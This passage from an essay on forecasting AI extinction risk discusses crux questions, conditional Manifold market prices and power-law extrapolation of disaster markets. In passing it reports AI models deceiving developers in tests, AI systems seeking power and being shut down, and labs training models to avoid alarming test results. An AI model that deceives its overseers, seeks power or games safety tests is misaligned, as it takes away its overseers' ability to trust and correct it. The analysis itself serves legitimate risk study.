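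A short-term question can settle a dispute about extinction risk when people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree on how it would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so by 2030 they would nearly agree about extinction. The real participants disagreed about how the events would change the risk as well as how likely the events were.

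They also expected the danger at different times. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Events before 2030 can't provide much evidence about a process that the sceptics expect to take four centuries.

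Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but their effects don't simply add up. An AI that METR finds able to replicate itself is probably also good at writing software, so a second Yes would add less information than the first. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these overlaps among its unanswered questions because participants in the collaboration gave estimates for only one crux at a time.

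### Which questions have an answer by late 2026

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, or earlier if the answer is Yes before then. Of the 75 interview questions, only one has a 2026 date, and the superforecasters and experts never rated it in depth. It resolves Yes if two of three conditions are met, one of which is commercial use of at least three apps written entirely by AI.

The clearest candidate for an early Yes is an interview question about deceptive AI. It resolves Yes if an AI deceives its developers or does damage while hiding its plans, or if a top lab publicly reports that one of its own leading systems behaved deceptively. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly reported deceptive behaviour by their models in tests, so a lenient judge could already answer Yes.

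Such a Yes would be less informative about extinction than the ratings suggest. The superforecasters gave the question a 32% chance of resolving Yes and said that a Yes would, on average, triple their estimate of the probability of extinction. Presumably few of them would triple it because of a lab's test report, and they may have been thinking of a costly incident. When a question can resolve Yes in several ways, it will often do so in the easiest way, but the forecaster's update averages over all of them.

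The lack of a Yes is also evidence, although it builds up gradually. Suppose that in the opening example half of the 20% chance fell before the end of 2026. If the warning sign hasn't appeared by then, the chance that it still will is 10/90, or 11%, and the risk of extinction should already be down from 10% to 7.8%. Anyone who waits for official resolutions will see the early Yes answers first and may become too pessimistic.

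### Warning signs and causes

None of these numbers shows that an event would itself make extinction more likely. McCaslin and colleagues allowed any statistical link, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants considered everything a Yes would suggest about the world. For instance, if the US passes strict AI laws by 2030, a forecaster might raise her estimate of extinction risk because she thinks something frightening must have happened first, even if she also thinks the laws reduce the danger.

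The question about power-seeking AI has the same ambiguity. It resolves Yes when developers try to disable such a system, which most people would want them to do. A Yes is bad news because it means the system existed, and a government that banned the shutdown to keep the answer at No would make things worse.

Suppose, in the opening example, that AI labs are careless in a fifth of all futures, where the risk of extinction is 30%, and careful in the rest, where it is 5%. A public accident happens in every careless future and no others. Seeing the accident should raise a forecaster's estimate from 10% to 30%. But if a regulator prevents the accident and changes nothing else, forecasters lose the warning, labs are just as likely to be careless, and the overall risk is still 10%.

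A correlation between a short-term question's answer and extinction is enough for someone who only wants to know how worried to be, but it becomes less reliable once people act on it. For example, a lab that knows which test result would alarm the public has a reason to train its models to avoid that result, whether or not the models become safer.

### The tree on Manifold

McCaslin and colleagues put several of the best questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* also has markets on the links themselves. Around May 2026, it showed these prices for AI reducing the population below 5,000 before 2100:

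| Indicator | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

The overall risk must lie between an indicator's Yes and No prices, because it is a weighted average of the two. This doesn't apply to the last row, where both prices assume a catastrophe. The revenue prices imply a risk of 13% or less, and the shutdown prices imply 13% or more. Both can be right only if the risk is 13%, revenue is practically certain to keep doubling, and a shutdown for power-seeking is practically impossible. It is not plausible that all three are true. Only about 230 mana had changed hands, apparently between two traders, so the prices reflect little more than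 their opinions.

More traders would only partly remove such inconsistencies, because these markets have the same payout problem as Manifold's other extinction questions. The indicator questions have much less of this problem, since someone who correctly predicts administrative disempowerment by 2030 can collect their winnings that year.

One could therefore take the probability of the indicator from a market and ask forecasters how much the indicator would change their estimate of the risk. If a market raised the chance of the warning sign in the opening example from 20% to 40%, the risk of extinction would become 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. This assumes that whatever moved the market affects the risk only through the sign. If the price rose because labs had started to publish more of their accidents, the sign would be more likely to appear but would be weaker evidence of danger, and 15%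 would be too high.

### From smaller disasters to extinction

A proposal made in 2026 starts from disasters that would leave most traders alive, as Stuart Armstrong's markets on near misses do. It would open markets on AI disasters of increasing size and use the prices to draw a curve of probability against deaths. The curve's expected shape comes from wars, plagues and financial crises, where small disasters are common and the worst ones are far larger than typical ones. Such patterns often resemble a *power law*, under which the chance of at least *x* deaths is

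$$P(\text{deaths}\ge x)=k\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant *k* sets the overall level, and *α* sets how quickly the chance falls as disasters grow. Multiplying the death toll by a given number always cuts the chance by the same proportion. Suppose market prices imply a 20% chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of one with at least 100,000. The chance then halves with every hundredfold increase in deaths. Extending the curve to eight billion deaths, which is 80,000 times the second threshold, gives about 1.8%.

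A small error in the prices becomes a large one at the end of the curve. If the second price were 8% instead of 10%, the estimate for extinction would be 0.8%, and at 12% it would be 3.4%. Real prices can produce much worse estimates. In the thinly traded Manifold questions mentioned earlier, a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths stood at 56%, higher than the 55% for one with at least 1,000. A power law through those two points rises with the death toll and puts extinction at about 62%.

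Even perfectly accurate prices would help only if the same curve continued to extinction. The 2008 Oxford conference poll allows a rough check of whether people believe it does. For natural pandemics, its medians for a million and a billion deaths imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction under a power law, but respondents gave 0.05%, one-fiftieth of that. For superintelligent AI, the same method implies about 4%, and respondents gave 5%. The close match doesn't support a power law for AI, because those respondents may have had in mind a single event that kills everyone or nearly everyone. People who expect AI to be dangerous in that way think the curve hardly falls and that there may be no smaller disasters first. The proposal treats them as overconfident, which may be right, but its markets couldn't prove them wrong before it was too late.

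The markets would also need a rule for what counts as an AI disaster. If a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that then escaped and killed ten million people, the deaths could be blamed on the AI, the laboratory's carelessness or both. The proposal leaves such cases to a judgement of how much the AI contributed compared with any obvious human blunder. If laboratory accidents like this counted, the price might mostly measure their risk, which could have a very different curve from the risk of an AI that acts against people.

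Finally, a smaller disaster can change the chance of a larger one. An accident that kills 10,000 people might frighten governments into strict controls, in which case a high price for small disasters could go with a low risk of extinction. Or it might show that nobody can control the technology. Manifold's thinly traded markets reflect this difference, with prices of 66% after an insufficient response to an AI catastrophe and 4% after an adequate one, but a curve based only on death tolls does not.
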